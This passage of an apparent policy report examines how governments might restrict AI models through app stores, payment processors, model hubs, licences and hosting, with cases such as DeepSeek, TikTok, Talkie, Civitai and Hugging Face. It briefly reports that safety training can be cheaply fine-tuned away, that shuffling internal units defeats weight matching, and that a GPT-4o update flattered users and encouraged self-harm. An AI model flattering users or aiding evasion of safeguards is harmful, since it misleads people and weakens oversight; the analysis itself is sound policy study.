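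Specialists disagree about whether DeepSeek broke the GDPR's rules on transferring personal data out of the EU. Kamp accused the company of breaking them, but Christakis replies that a foreign company makes no transfer in the legal sense when it collects data directly from users. When someone in Berlin types a question into DeepSeek, it goes straight to DeepSeek's servers in China, and no company in the EU passes it on. Christakis cites guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which use almost exactly this situation as an example of a case the transfer rules do not cover.

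DeepSeek would still have to obey the rest of the GDPR, including the security rules that the Garante had relied on, but Kamp's notice cited the transfer rules. DeepSeek's privacy policy left open whether users were providing their data directly or a transfer was taking place. To accept the notice, lawyers at Apple and Google would have had to side with the regulator on a point that was open to serious dispute, and they had no power to make DeepSeek produce evidence.

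Kamp's best defence is that she had no better options left. DeepSeek had ignored her request and had no office in the EU, and European fines against Clearview, a company in a similar position, had gone unpaid. Her notice also left Apple and Google free to refuse, and they did not remove the app, despite the common fear that platforms will delete whatever an authority complains about to avoid trouble.

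Christakis accepts that regulators lack a good tool against companies that refuse to cooperate. He proposes that they issue a formal order under Article 9 of the same Act, but only after the GDPR's own procedures have failed. The order would be binding, and the companies could challenge it in court. An authority, rather than Apple and Google, would then decide whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

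This answers the objection that stores would be acting as judges, but it may not be available everywhere. Article 9 regulates how authorities send orders to platforms but does not give them the power to issue any. A data protection authority would need to find that power in another European or national law. The Garante faced a similar gap in its powers when it wanted internet providers to block DeepSeek.

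A recent judgment of the EU's highest court, concerning the online marketplace company Russmedia, could strengthen the regulators' position. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* argues that national courts are now more likely to treat privacy complaints separately from other complaints about illegal content. A platform facing a privacy complaint might then lose its usual protection from liability, and might even have to check material before publishing it. If courts applied this reasoning to app stores, ignoring a notice like Kamp's would become riskier. But they would have to extend it considerably, from a post that contains someone's personal data to an app that collects data after people install it.

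### The American law against TikTok

The United States gave the stores a much stronger reason to act. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. After that date, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and other companies could not host it there. Violations carried a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who got or kept access to the app as a result. A store that let 100,000 people download TikTok would have risked a penalty of up to $500 million.

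Late on 18 January, TikTok began telling its 170 million American users that it was unavailable, and the app disappeared from both stores (Axios' *TikTok goes dark and disappears from app stores* (2025)). President Biden had declined to enforce the law on his last day in office, and Donald Trump, who took over the next day, had indicated he would try to keep TikTok running. The stores removed it anyway, probably because of the penalties. Apple said only that it was "obligated to follow the laws in the jurisdictions where it operates" (MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025)).

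TikTok was back online after about 18 hours, according to iDrop News' *The Great ByteDance Blockade*. TikTok said Trump had assured its service providers that they would not face penalties. Apple and Google were more cautious. On the day of Trump's inauguration, heise's *TikTok blocking egg dance* noted that Americans could use TikTok again but still could not download it from Apple. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, but the stores still kept TikTok out because the law remained in force. Both restored it on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not be penalised.

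Apple and Google therefore kept one of the most popular apps in the country out of their stores for almost four weeks under a law that neither the outgoing nor the incoming president wanted to enforce. They left DeepSeek in their German stores although a regulator had called it illegal. The obvious difference between the two cases is how much Apple and Google could lose by refusing.

Apple also removed many lesser-known ByteDance products, including the AI study assistant Gauth and the video game Marvel Snap. The law targeted apps by their owner, so it also covered products unlike TikTok.

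But even this law had little effect on people who had already installed TikTok, who could keep using it once its servers were running again, even while it was missing from the stores. The rule against hosting could have done much more, because TikTok relied on American companies to run its service in the United States, and without them the installed app would have had nothing to connect to. A similar rule would do less against DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on servers in China, although it could reach American companies that host DeepSeek's models.

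ByteDance eventually gave up control of TikTok in the United States to a joint venture, keeping a 15% stake. TikTok is available in American app stores, but Apple now uses a location check to block other ByteDance apps there, such as Doubao.

### Talkie's removal without a government order

In November 2026 Apple removed the AI app Talkie from its stores around the world, although no government is reported to have ordered the removal. Talkie lets people chat with invented characters, many of them romantic. MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, runs it through a subsidiary in Singapore. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October across its app and website, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

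ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, had collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States whose children had received sexual and abusive messages from Talkie's characters. Apple removed the app after the reporters asked it for comment, citing sexual content, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) cites tracking data showing that, between 17 and 18 November, the app disappeared from all 51 national stores that had offered it. Other reports date the removal to the following week.

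Google did not remove Talkie at first, and the app was still on Google Play on 24 November, with more than 50 million downloads. Its website and the copies already on iPhones also still worked. On 28 November the American listing on Google Play rated it as suitable for teenagers, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*. The Express Tribune had reported an 18+ rating in both stores, so the rating may vary between countries.

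Apple had removed Talkie once before, in 2024, over objectionable material created by users. MiniMax launched a new version in 2025. A company that loses its listing can change its product and apply again, so even a delisting that the store decides on alone need not be permanent.

| Case | Who wanted the app removed | What the stores risked by refusing | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, Brazil, 2014 | A court | 20,000 reais a day | Apple delisted it; Google and Microsoft had not complied in the first days |
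| DeepSeek, Germany, 2025 | A data protection authority | No direct penalty | Both kept it |
| TikTok, United States, 2025 | Congress | Up to $5,000 per user | Both removed it for almost four weeks |
| Talkie, worldwide, 2026 | No government; journalists had asked Apple about it | Bad publicity | Apple removed it; Google still offered it when reporters checked |

Apple did far more about Talkie than Kamp had requested for DeepSeek, without being legally obliged to. Sexual messages to children clearly breach a store's rules, and few customers will complain if the store acts. Apple's rules have also long required apps to obey local law, as 9to5Mac noted in the Secret case, so Apple could have used them against DeepSeek. But it would first have had to decide that DeepSeek was breaking the law, and it had apparently preferred not to rule on that.

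A government cannot rely on this kind of help. Apple's decision did nothing for children with Android phones, and no authority could have made Google do the same without issuing its own order.

### Who can refuse a payment

Talkie's removal also affected the income of MiniMax, which earned more than 60% of its 2024 revenue from Talkie and its Chinese version. If Apple applied the same terms to Talkie as to ByteDance's apps, iPhone users could no longer start a subscription inside the app. App stores both distribute apps and process payments, and several other businesses can also refuse payments.

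Suppose someone in Madrid pays €20 a month by card for a foreign chatbot. The AI company's payment processor, a business that handles card payments for sellers, sends a request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank in Spain, which approves or rejects it. If the bank approves, the money goes to the AI company's bank. The payment fails if any of these businesses refuses to take part.

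| Who refuses | Which payments stop | How the customer might still pay |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's bank | Those of that bank's customers | With a card from another bank |
| The card network | Those made with its cards | With another network's card, by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency |
| The seller's processor or bank | All the card payments it handles for that seller | Through a new processor, if one accepts the seller |
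| The app store | Those made inside the app | On the seller's website |

A government that wants to stop only its own residents from paying an AI company can act through the banks it licenses. It does not need to find the company or its payment processor, and the company can still charge customers elsewhere. A processor's refusal is much broader because it can end a seller's card payments from every country at once.

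Payments can be a weak point for an online seller. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought medicines, counterfeit goods and software from sellers who advertised through spam, then traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The sellers could replace a website or server within hours, but few banks would work with them, and finding a new one took much longer. Unlike most AI companies, however, these sellers had no product to offer without payment.

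### Civitai and its card processor

The best-documented case involving AI is Civitai, an American site where people share image models and use them to make pictures and videos. Users can download many of the models for free. Civitai earns money by selling memberships and "Buzz", a currency for generating images on its servers. The site allowed pornography, and the technology publication 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

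In the spring of 2025, Civitai changed its rules to try to satisfy its payment companies. It banned images of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people, and made such content harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Even so, Civitai announced on 20 May that its card processor would stop serving it three days later, and the processor left a day early, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

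Civitai blamed payment companies' policy of treating AI image sites as high risk, especially those that allow user-made adult material, and did not mention any government order. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* also described the cut-off as the processor's decision.

Without card payments, users could no longer buy Buzz or start or renew memberships in the usual way. Civitai had encouraged them to buy a year's membership or a large supply of Buzz before the deadline. It promised to accept cryptocurrency and direct transfers from American bank accounts within about a week, and said it had enough money to continue for months. The site stayed open, but the company expected to pay creators of models and images less because their share depended on its revenue.

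While looking for a new processor, Civitai went further and, within days, banned all models and images depicting real people. It told users that the ban was a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners", as quoted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Pressure from payment companies thus led one of the main sites distributing these models to remove them, which years of criticism had failed to do.

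Civitai kept some pornography on its site despite payment companies' objections. In October 2025 it turned Civitai Green, a version without adult content, into a separate platform that took credit cards (Civitai, 2025). Adult images stayed on the main site, where generating them required a paid type of Buzz.

Another image site, Tensor.Art, gave in to pressure from payment companies. It announced that it was "temporarily" restricting models and tools for making pornography or depicting celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. People who made such models were running out of easy places to publish them. This is evidence that payment pressure can change what popular sites offer, but it does not show how many people stopped using the models, since neither site could delete copies that users had already downloaded.

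### Paid subscriptions and free chatbots

Payment refusal hurts a service in proportion to how much it depends on paying customers. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in a country and 5% of them subscribe. If every bank there refused to pay the company, at most 500,000 people would lose their subscriptions, and most could keep using the free version. The other 9.5 million would be unaffected unless the company decided it could no longer afford to serve them.

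Refusing payments would have been almost useless to Italy. DeepSeek charged nothing for its chatbot there or for downloading its weights, so Italian banks had no payments from those users to stop. Banks could have refused payments from businesses that used DeepSeek's paid API, but those businesses could have paid a third-party host for access to the same models instead.

A company like OpenAI or Anthropic has much more to lose, because it sells subscriptions and API access in many countries. But the threat of losing those sales may be enough to make it obey a halt order, even if banks don't block its payments. Refusing payments is most useful against a company that earns a lot in a country but has no office there and ignores its regulators.

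## Orders to the sites that distribute model weights

Cutting off payments does not stop people from downloading free weights. A government can instead send an order to the model hubs that distribute them.

### How a model hub works

Anyone with an account on Hugging Face can create a repository, an online folder that holds a model's weights, a description and a licence. Each file has its own link, so a company's software can fetch a model without anyone visiting the site. Hugging Face also runs Spaces, small web applications that let visitors try a model in their browser, and rents machines to customers who want to run models.

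Uploaders can gate a repository, so that visitors must log in, accept the licence and give contact details before downloading anything. Gates vary a lot in strictness. For Llama 2, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list from outside the hub, under an arrangement with Meta. But Gorwa and Veale (2023) report in *Moderating model marketplaces* that hubs did not normally verify contact details, and they suggest that such gates may be little more than "friction theatre".

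Once people have downloaded a model, they can upload it again under their own accounts, either unchanged or modified. Developers also post their own models on several sites. The licence for an image model from Tencent (2025) lists addresses on GitHub, Hugging Face and two Chinese sites, ModelScope and GitCode, so an order to Hugging Face would affect only one of the four.

### Which courts can reach the hubs

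Gorwa and Veale studied how hubs decide what to remove, drawing on the hubs' published rules, terms of service and public discussions. They looked closely at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and listed eleven hubs as of November 2023. Nine were American or partly American, so a US court could compel them. Hugging Face was based in both the United States and France, which gives European authorities a company within reach, unlike with DeepSeek. ModelScope, which was not on the list, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba and is subject to Chinese courts.

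Hugging Face may soon have more to lose by refusing an order. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion and keep it an open platform (Taha 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). A government with little leverage over a website that gives files away may have much more once that website belongs to a company that sells chips in its country.

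European law was not designed for hubs. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Hugging Face published no comparable figure. The AI Act does not treat hubs as developers or users of the models they store. However, Gorwa and Veale point out that the EU's general product safety rules will let AI regulators order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate. Such orders would be binding, unlike the notice that Berlin's data protection commissioner sent to Apple and Google.

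### What a hub can do with an order

| Response | Who can no longer download from the repository | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Everyone | Other hubs, and copies in other repositories |
| Hide it in one country | Visitors who appear to be there | A VPN, and all of the above |
| Require a login or approval | People who will not or cannot register | False details, if the hub does not check them |
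| Refuse | Nobody | Everything, unless the government blocks the whole hub |

Hubs usually prefer to restrict a model rather than delete it when it has some legitimate use. In 2018 GitHub let only logged-in users download a popular face-swapping tool, and it seems to have dropped that requirement in 2019.

Hugging Face considered something similar in June 2022, after the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. The chief executive first proposed leaving the model up with warnings but disabling the feature for trying it in a browser. Staff could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research, and they eventually blocked downloads altogether, although no government had asked them to.

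A country's courts may also be unwilling or unable to demand a worldwide deletion. In July 2026 Britain's Ofcom (2026) said that further changes to a foreign suicide forum, which had already blocked most British visitors, would affect users worldwide and were beyond UK jurisdiction. It also said it could no longer seek a court order to block the forum. If the same reasoning applied to an American hub, the most Britain could achieve under the law Ofcom was enforcing would be to have the hub hide a repository from British visitors.

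### China's block of Hugging Face

China blocked the whole Hugging Face site. Users there reported trouble reaching it in May 2023. Access returned, but from at least 12 September the site was again unreachable without a VPN, according to *Hugging Face Blocked!*, an anonymous article credited to L-Squared in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Hugging Face later confirmed the block and called it "regrettable".

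The reason is unclear. The most likely explanation, according to L-Squared, is that Hugging Face offered models and demonstrations that did not comply with China's rules on generative AI, which had taken effect on 15 August. The rules require public AI services to follow China's controls on online speech, and some to register with the internet regulator. Hugging Face hosted more than 300,000 model repositories by then, so blocking the site was far easier than examining them. The block also cut off many models that had nothing to do with politics.

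One engineer in Beijing spent almost a month trying to get the site back. He phoned and emailed one government body after another, and told the national cybersecurity emergency centre that training models had become almost impossible. Researchers at companies and universities were less affected because they often had legal access to a VPN. Individual programmers and beginners often lacked that access and had reason to be nervous about using a VPN, because the authorities had recently confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one.

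Chinese hubs were at first a poor substitute for Hugging Face. A search for Meta's Llama models found about 200 results on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, and more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. By the end of July 2023, ModelScope had over 1,000 models and claimed 2 million developers, but L-Squared reported that companies were reluctant to put their work on a competitor's hub. Baidu's hub required contributors to use Baidu's software framework.

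Berger and Shavitt found Chinese resolvers still blocking Hugging Face in the spring of 2024. Chinese companies published their best-known models there anyway, and by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on the site, according to *Two Loops*, Luong's (2026) report for a US congressional commission. Chinese companies also used foreign models, as when DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama 3.

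China's leading AI companies had narrowed the gap with their American rivals by 2026, although one commenter had predicted in 2023 that the block would leave China "inevitably" behind in AI. Students and hobbyists without a VPN may still have fallen behind, but these figures do not cover them.

### The models of Xi Jinping singing

In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, including at least two that imitated him singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of President Biden remained available.

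Hugging Face cited a software licence as its reason. The singing models relied on so-vits-svc, a free program that converts one singing voice into another. Its terms forbid "religious and political activities". A user quoted this clause in a complaint about one of the Spaces (arcadiaaa123, in *Legal issue(s)*), and a moderator disabled the Space. In another case, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed the model and added that impersonating someone without consent also broke the site's rules.

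It is less clear who was behind the requests. Hugging Face keeps a public register of the takedown notices it receives, but had blacked out part of the August 2023 notice. After journalists reported on Gorwa and Veale's findings, it revealed more and said the request came from the rights holder. The register now attributes all three entries about Xi to so-vits-svc. Gorwa and Veale still could not tell whether officials had pressured whoever made the request.

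Some of the evidence counts against a secret deal with Beijing. The first entry dates from August 2022, a year before the long block began, and the removals did not get the site unblocked. Hugging Face also left another Xi singing Space up, which was still running in June 2024 despite an identical complaint from arcadiaaa123. A moderator who acted on some complaints and missed others would explain that pattern, and might also explain why the Biden models stayed up, if nobody complained about them.

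GitHub handled a similar request differently. In 2021 Chinese authorities asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they broke Chinese law. Many were still available from Europe when Gorwa and Veale checked, so GitHub had apparently refused to delete them for everyone.

The comparison suggests that a licence can extend a restriction to more countries than a government order can. An American company can ignore Chinese speech law, but Hugging Face's rules let it restrict any content that breaks an applicable licence, wherever the user lives. The licence for Baichuan 2, a language model from China, forbids users to violate Chinese law. If Hugging Face enforced that term literally, it would apply Chinese law to a French or Brazilian user's version of the model. Gorwa and Veale argue that hubs should not volunteer to enforce such terms, and should at most recognise a list of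 licences they have approved in advance.

### What the public record shows about government requests

Hugging Face's register of *takedown notices* listed 15 requests between June 2022 and July 2024. Most came from companies and rights groups protecting their property, such as Stability AI, the New York Times and the owner of Pokémon. Meta sent one in March 2023 about its first Llama model, which had leaked. The only government body on the list was the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the US military. The list included no government order to remove a foreign model from the site.

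Hugging Face was still updating the register in May 2026, but it is hard to know how complete it is. When Gorwa and Veale checked in 2023, the register had no request for one of the removed Xi repositories, though an entry appeared later. GitHub promises more, saying it publishes every government takedown request it processes.

Governments can also put pressure on a hub without issuing an order. On 28 July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported that Hugging Face lacked the tools to enforce its own ban on sexual images made without consent. It found that almost three quarters of the requests in the site's biggest Spaces were sexual, according to MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026). Two days later Hugging Face received a letter about the problem that cited the report. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) has published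 the letter.

Hugging Face's rules give it broad grounds to act. By August 2026 uploaders had to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that a model could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Enforcement is less consistent. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in October 2026 the site removed one model that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up.

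### Civitai's withdrawal from Britain

A site that hosts models may block a country's users without receiving any order. Civitai, an image-model site, blocked visitors from the United Kingdom at the end of 24 July 2025. *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, by Shakes Fist, quotes the site's apology to British users.

The cause was the Online Safety Act, the law under which Ofcom later fined 4chan. *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository* reproduces Civitai's notice to British visitors, which listed age checks, complicated risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Civitai said it had looked into complying and decided it was not feasible. The company reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

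The withdrawal went much further than an order about particular models would have, because British users lost the whole site, including models for drawing landscapes or cartoon animals. But the site was only geoblocked, so they could still reach it with a VPN, and they could also look for the same models on another hub. Leaving does not necessarily end a regulator's scrutiny either, as Ofcom (2025) said in October 2025 that sites that had restricted British users would stay on its watchlist.

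When a hub leaves a country rather than comply with an order, the government reduces access to models with unusually little effort, since the hub does the work. But the government doesn't choose which models become unavailable. A large hub with a legal department might comply and stay while a small one leaves, regardless of which hosts the more dangerous models.

### Licences that exclude whole countries

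Some developers publish weights worldwide but exclude certain places in the licence. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, released in September 2025, opens by stating that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. An earlier licence for its video model has the same exclusion. Meta does not license the versions of Llama 3.2 that can read images to people who live in the EU or companies based there, though this restriction does not apply to people who only use a product built on the model.

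A licence term does not stop a download, because the hub's server sends the file to anyone who follows the link unless the uploader or the hub has set up a gate that checks the visitor's location. A gate that asks visitors for their country works only if they answer truthfully. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* lists the weights of one of Tencent's language models, published under the same kind of licence, as available through Hugging Face.

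The term changes the legal position of the person who has the file. Someone in Germany who runs the model has no permission from Tencent and may be infringing its copyright. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, a user in the EU, asked other users of an image-making program whether he could post or sell videos made with the model, or should avoid using it at all. A large company's lawyers would probably advise against using it. A hobbyist who never publishes anything has little to fear, because Tencent is unlikely to find out.

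A country exclusion works best against businesses, which are visible and have money to lose. It also depends entirely on the developer, who can drop it or choose not to enforce it. A government that wants the model removed cannot enforce Tencent's copyright on the company's behalf.

### Removing a repository and removing a model

If a court orders Hugging Face to remove a Qwen model, the site can disable Alibaba's own repository in minutes. But Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on the site by March 2026, and each can have its own repository, name and uploader.

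Derivatives differ in how much they change the original model. Some are exact copies under new names. Some uploaders compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 at 4 bits, and the compressed version usually works almost as well. Other uploaders fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, perhaps to answer legal questions or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

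The order therefore has to define what it covers. If it names only Alibaba's Qwen repository, users can switch to a compressed copy from another repository the same day. If it covers everything descended from Qwen, it also covers a Brazilian student's translation model. DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1 are even harder to classify, because some descend from Qwen and others from Meta's Llama. An order against DeepSeek might cover a model built on Meta's weights, while an order against Qwen might cover one that carries DeepSeek's name. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a given model.

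Checking 100,000 derivatives by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. A hub could start with the few hundred that people download most, which might cover most of the use. But the people a government worries about most could then use a derivative the hub hasn't checked.

### What file matching could catch

A hub could automate some of this work by calculating a hash for every file. A hash is a short fingerprint that depends only on the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names are, so the hub could reject exact copies of a banned model as people upload them.

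The method fails as soon as the file changes. Changing a single weight from 0.4213 to 0.4214 produces a completely different hash, although no user would notice a difference in the model. Compression and fine-tuning alter far more. Even saving the same weights in another file format produces a new hash.

A more tolerant check would compare the weights themselves. One standard measure of similarity between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, is

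similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

If three weights in the original model are 0.42, −0.17 and 0.88, they might become 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9 in a compressed copy. The top of the fraction is then 0.994 and the bottom is about 0.995, so the similarity is 0.999. A match this close could happen by chance with three weights, but almost certainly not with millions.

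| What someone uploads | Does the hash match? | Are the weights similar? |
|---|---|---|
| The same file under a new name | Yes | Yes |
| The same weights in another format | No | Yes |
| A compressed version | No | Usually |
| A fine-tuned version | No | Usually |
| A new model trained on the original's answers | No | No |

To run this check, the hub would need a copy of the banned weights and would have to convert each upload into a comparable form. An uploader who knew about the check could also shuffle the order of the model's internal units, which would scramble the comparison without changing the model's answers. Casper and colleagues say that ways of tracing a model's origin still need research.

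Many uploaders name the original model in their description, so a text search will find their uploads. Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs scan descriptions for suspicious words, but they also report that people on Civitai used coded labels to hide what their models were for, so a search would find the honest uploaders first. None of these methods can show whether a derivative is dangerous, and they saw little sign that anyone could easily automate that judgement.

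### How useful hubs are as points of control

Hubs appeal to regulators because a few of them distribute so many models. Hugging Face had more than 18 million users by September 2026. Gorwa and Veale call it a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because major laboratories and universities publish there and many companies' software links to it. Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible.

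The record on individual models is less encouraging. In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude images of women, after its creator had withdrawn it. Several imitations were on GitHub in the autumn of 2023. GitHub is a large company whose rules already banned this material, but it either could not keep it off the site or did not try hard enough.

The threat of removal can also speed up copying. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked, and said he would no longer put off downloading anything. Civitai later launched a private storage feature, which it advertised as a way to keep models after they were deleted from the site. If a court gives a hub a week's notice of an order, users may have time to save the files before the hub removes them.

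Hubs can also remove material by mistake. In October 2020 the American record industry got GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos. After an outcry and legal advice, GitHub restored it and set up a $1 million fund to help programmers contest such claims. It is usually harder to judge whether an AI model is dangerous than whether a program breaks copy protection, and most hubs have far fewer lawyers than GitHub. Gorwa and Veale propose that anyone who reports a model be required to supply a standard pack of evidence, so that the hub does not have to take the accusation on trust or investigate from scratch. That would help with honest complaints, but someone would still have to check the evidence.

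Strict control of the main hubs could push people towards sites that courts can't reach. Shoggoth, a hub that appeared in 2023, spreads its files across users' computers, so there is no company that a court could order to delete them. People can also evade an order without such a site if the model is on a hub in its developer's home country. Congress or the White House could make Hugging Face delete Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Alibaba would still have the weights on ModelScope, which it runs itself. Americans could download them from there unless their internet providers blocked the site.

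## Copies that have already been downloaded

A hub can delete a repository in minutes, but copies already downloaded keep working, which is why Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible. Nobody has a list of these copies or can switch them off remotely. But many are of little use to their holders, because running a large model takes far more expensive equipment than storing it.

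### Why nobody can recall published weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but anyone who had already downloaded the faulty one could have kept using it.

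A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, limit how many requests a customer sends, close accounts, update safeguards and shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these powers over a copy once someone downloads it. The copy runs without an internet connection and sends the developer no record of what people ask it.

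Researchers are working on ways to trace copies, for example by giving a model a distinctive behaviour or hiding a pattern in its weights. Bengio and colleagues report that making these marks survive changes to the model is still an open problem. Even a durable mark would help only an investigator who could already examine the weights or the model's answers, so it would not reveal a copy running in a private office.

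The holder can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the model itself can generate the training examples, so an attacker may not need to write them. One skilled person can then share the altered version with thousands of people who could not have made it.

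### Keeping a file and running it

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters it has (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and how many bits the file uses for each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so

storage in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they take up 671 GB, which fits on a cheap external drive. To answer at a normal speed, however, the model has to fit in the fast memory of AI chips. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100s, a common data centre chip, has 640 GB of this memory (80 GB per chip). That is slightly too little for R1, even before counting the memory used by each conversation. Running R1 at normal speed therefore requires a server with newer, larger chips, or more than one server.

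The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier compression example takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are larger than R1. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). The formula gives 1.4 terabytes (TB), or 1,400 GB, but the actual download is 1.56 TB (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), partly because this 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. In October the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

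| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | What can run it at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | A laptop |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | A server with several large AI chips |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 8 (assumed) | 1,000 GB | A server with several large AI chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of the largest AI chips |

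vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips. Each MI355X has 288 GiB of memory, according to AMD, so eight have about 2.5 TB, which leaves room for the model's working data.

Someone without such a server can rent one. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, an older chip that the official instructions do not list. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. The rental price was $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days of continuous use. Few individuals would pay that, but an eight-hour session would cost $512, which a criminal group could easily afford.

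A cheap machine can also run a large model, very slowly, by reading the weights from a drive as it needs them. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 52 GB, and a fast drive reads around 7 GB a second, so each token would take about seven seconds. A 500-word answer, or roughly 670 tokens, would take well over an hour, and the reasoning Kimi K3 writes out before it answers would add to the wait. A patient person might accept this for a single question, but not for a programming task that involves hundreds of steps.

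### Which users a halt could still affect

Most people who use Kimi K3 have probably never downloaded it. On the day Moonshot AI released the weights, Willison found seven companies already selling access through OpenRouter. If all such hosts stopped, someone with only a laptop could no longer use the model, even if they had the whole file saved on a drive.

Tse and colleagues sort those who might misuse open weights by their resources, from ordinary users to organisations comparable to an AI developer. The same scale helps show whom a halt could affect if every host obeyed it.

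| User | A 7-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person with a laptop | Keeps using it | Loses it |
| Skilled developer with one server | Keeps using it | Keeps it only if the server has the largest chips |
| Professional team that rents chips | Keeps using it | Keeps it unless the rental companies refuse |
| State or large company with a data centre | Keeps using it | Keeps using it |

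The accounting formula given at the start can be used to estimate how much use would continue after a halt order, here with invented shares. If 95% of a large model's use runs through hosts and 5% on users' own machines, and a tenth of the hosted use continues through foreign hosts that ignore the order, the remaining share is R = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145. The order therefore stops about 85% of use. For a small model with half its use on people's own machines, the same order leaves R = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55, so it stops 45%. Nobody knows the real shares, because use on private machines leaves no public trace.

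A government can still limit access to a model after its weights are released. It could take Kimi K3 away from most of the public if the hosts cooperated. It would have much less success against the users who worry security officials most. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because other people lack the equipment to run them.

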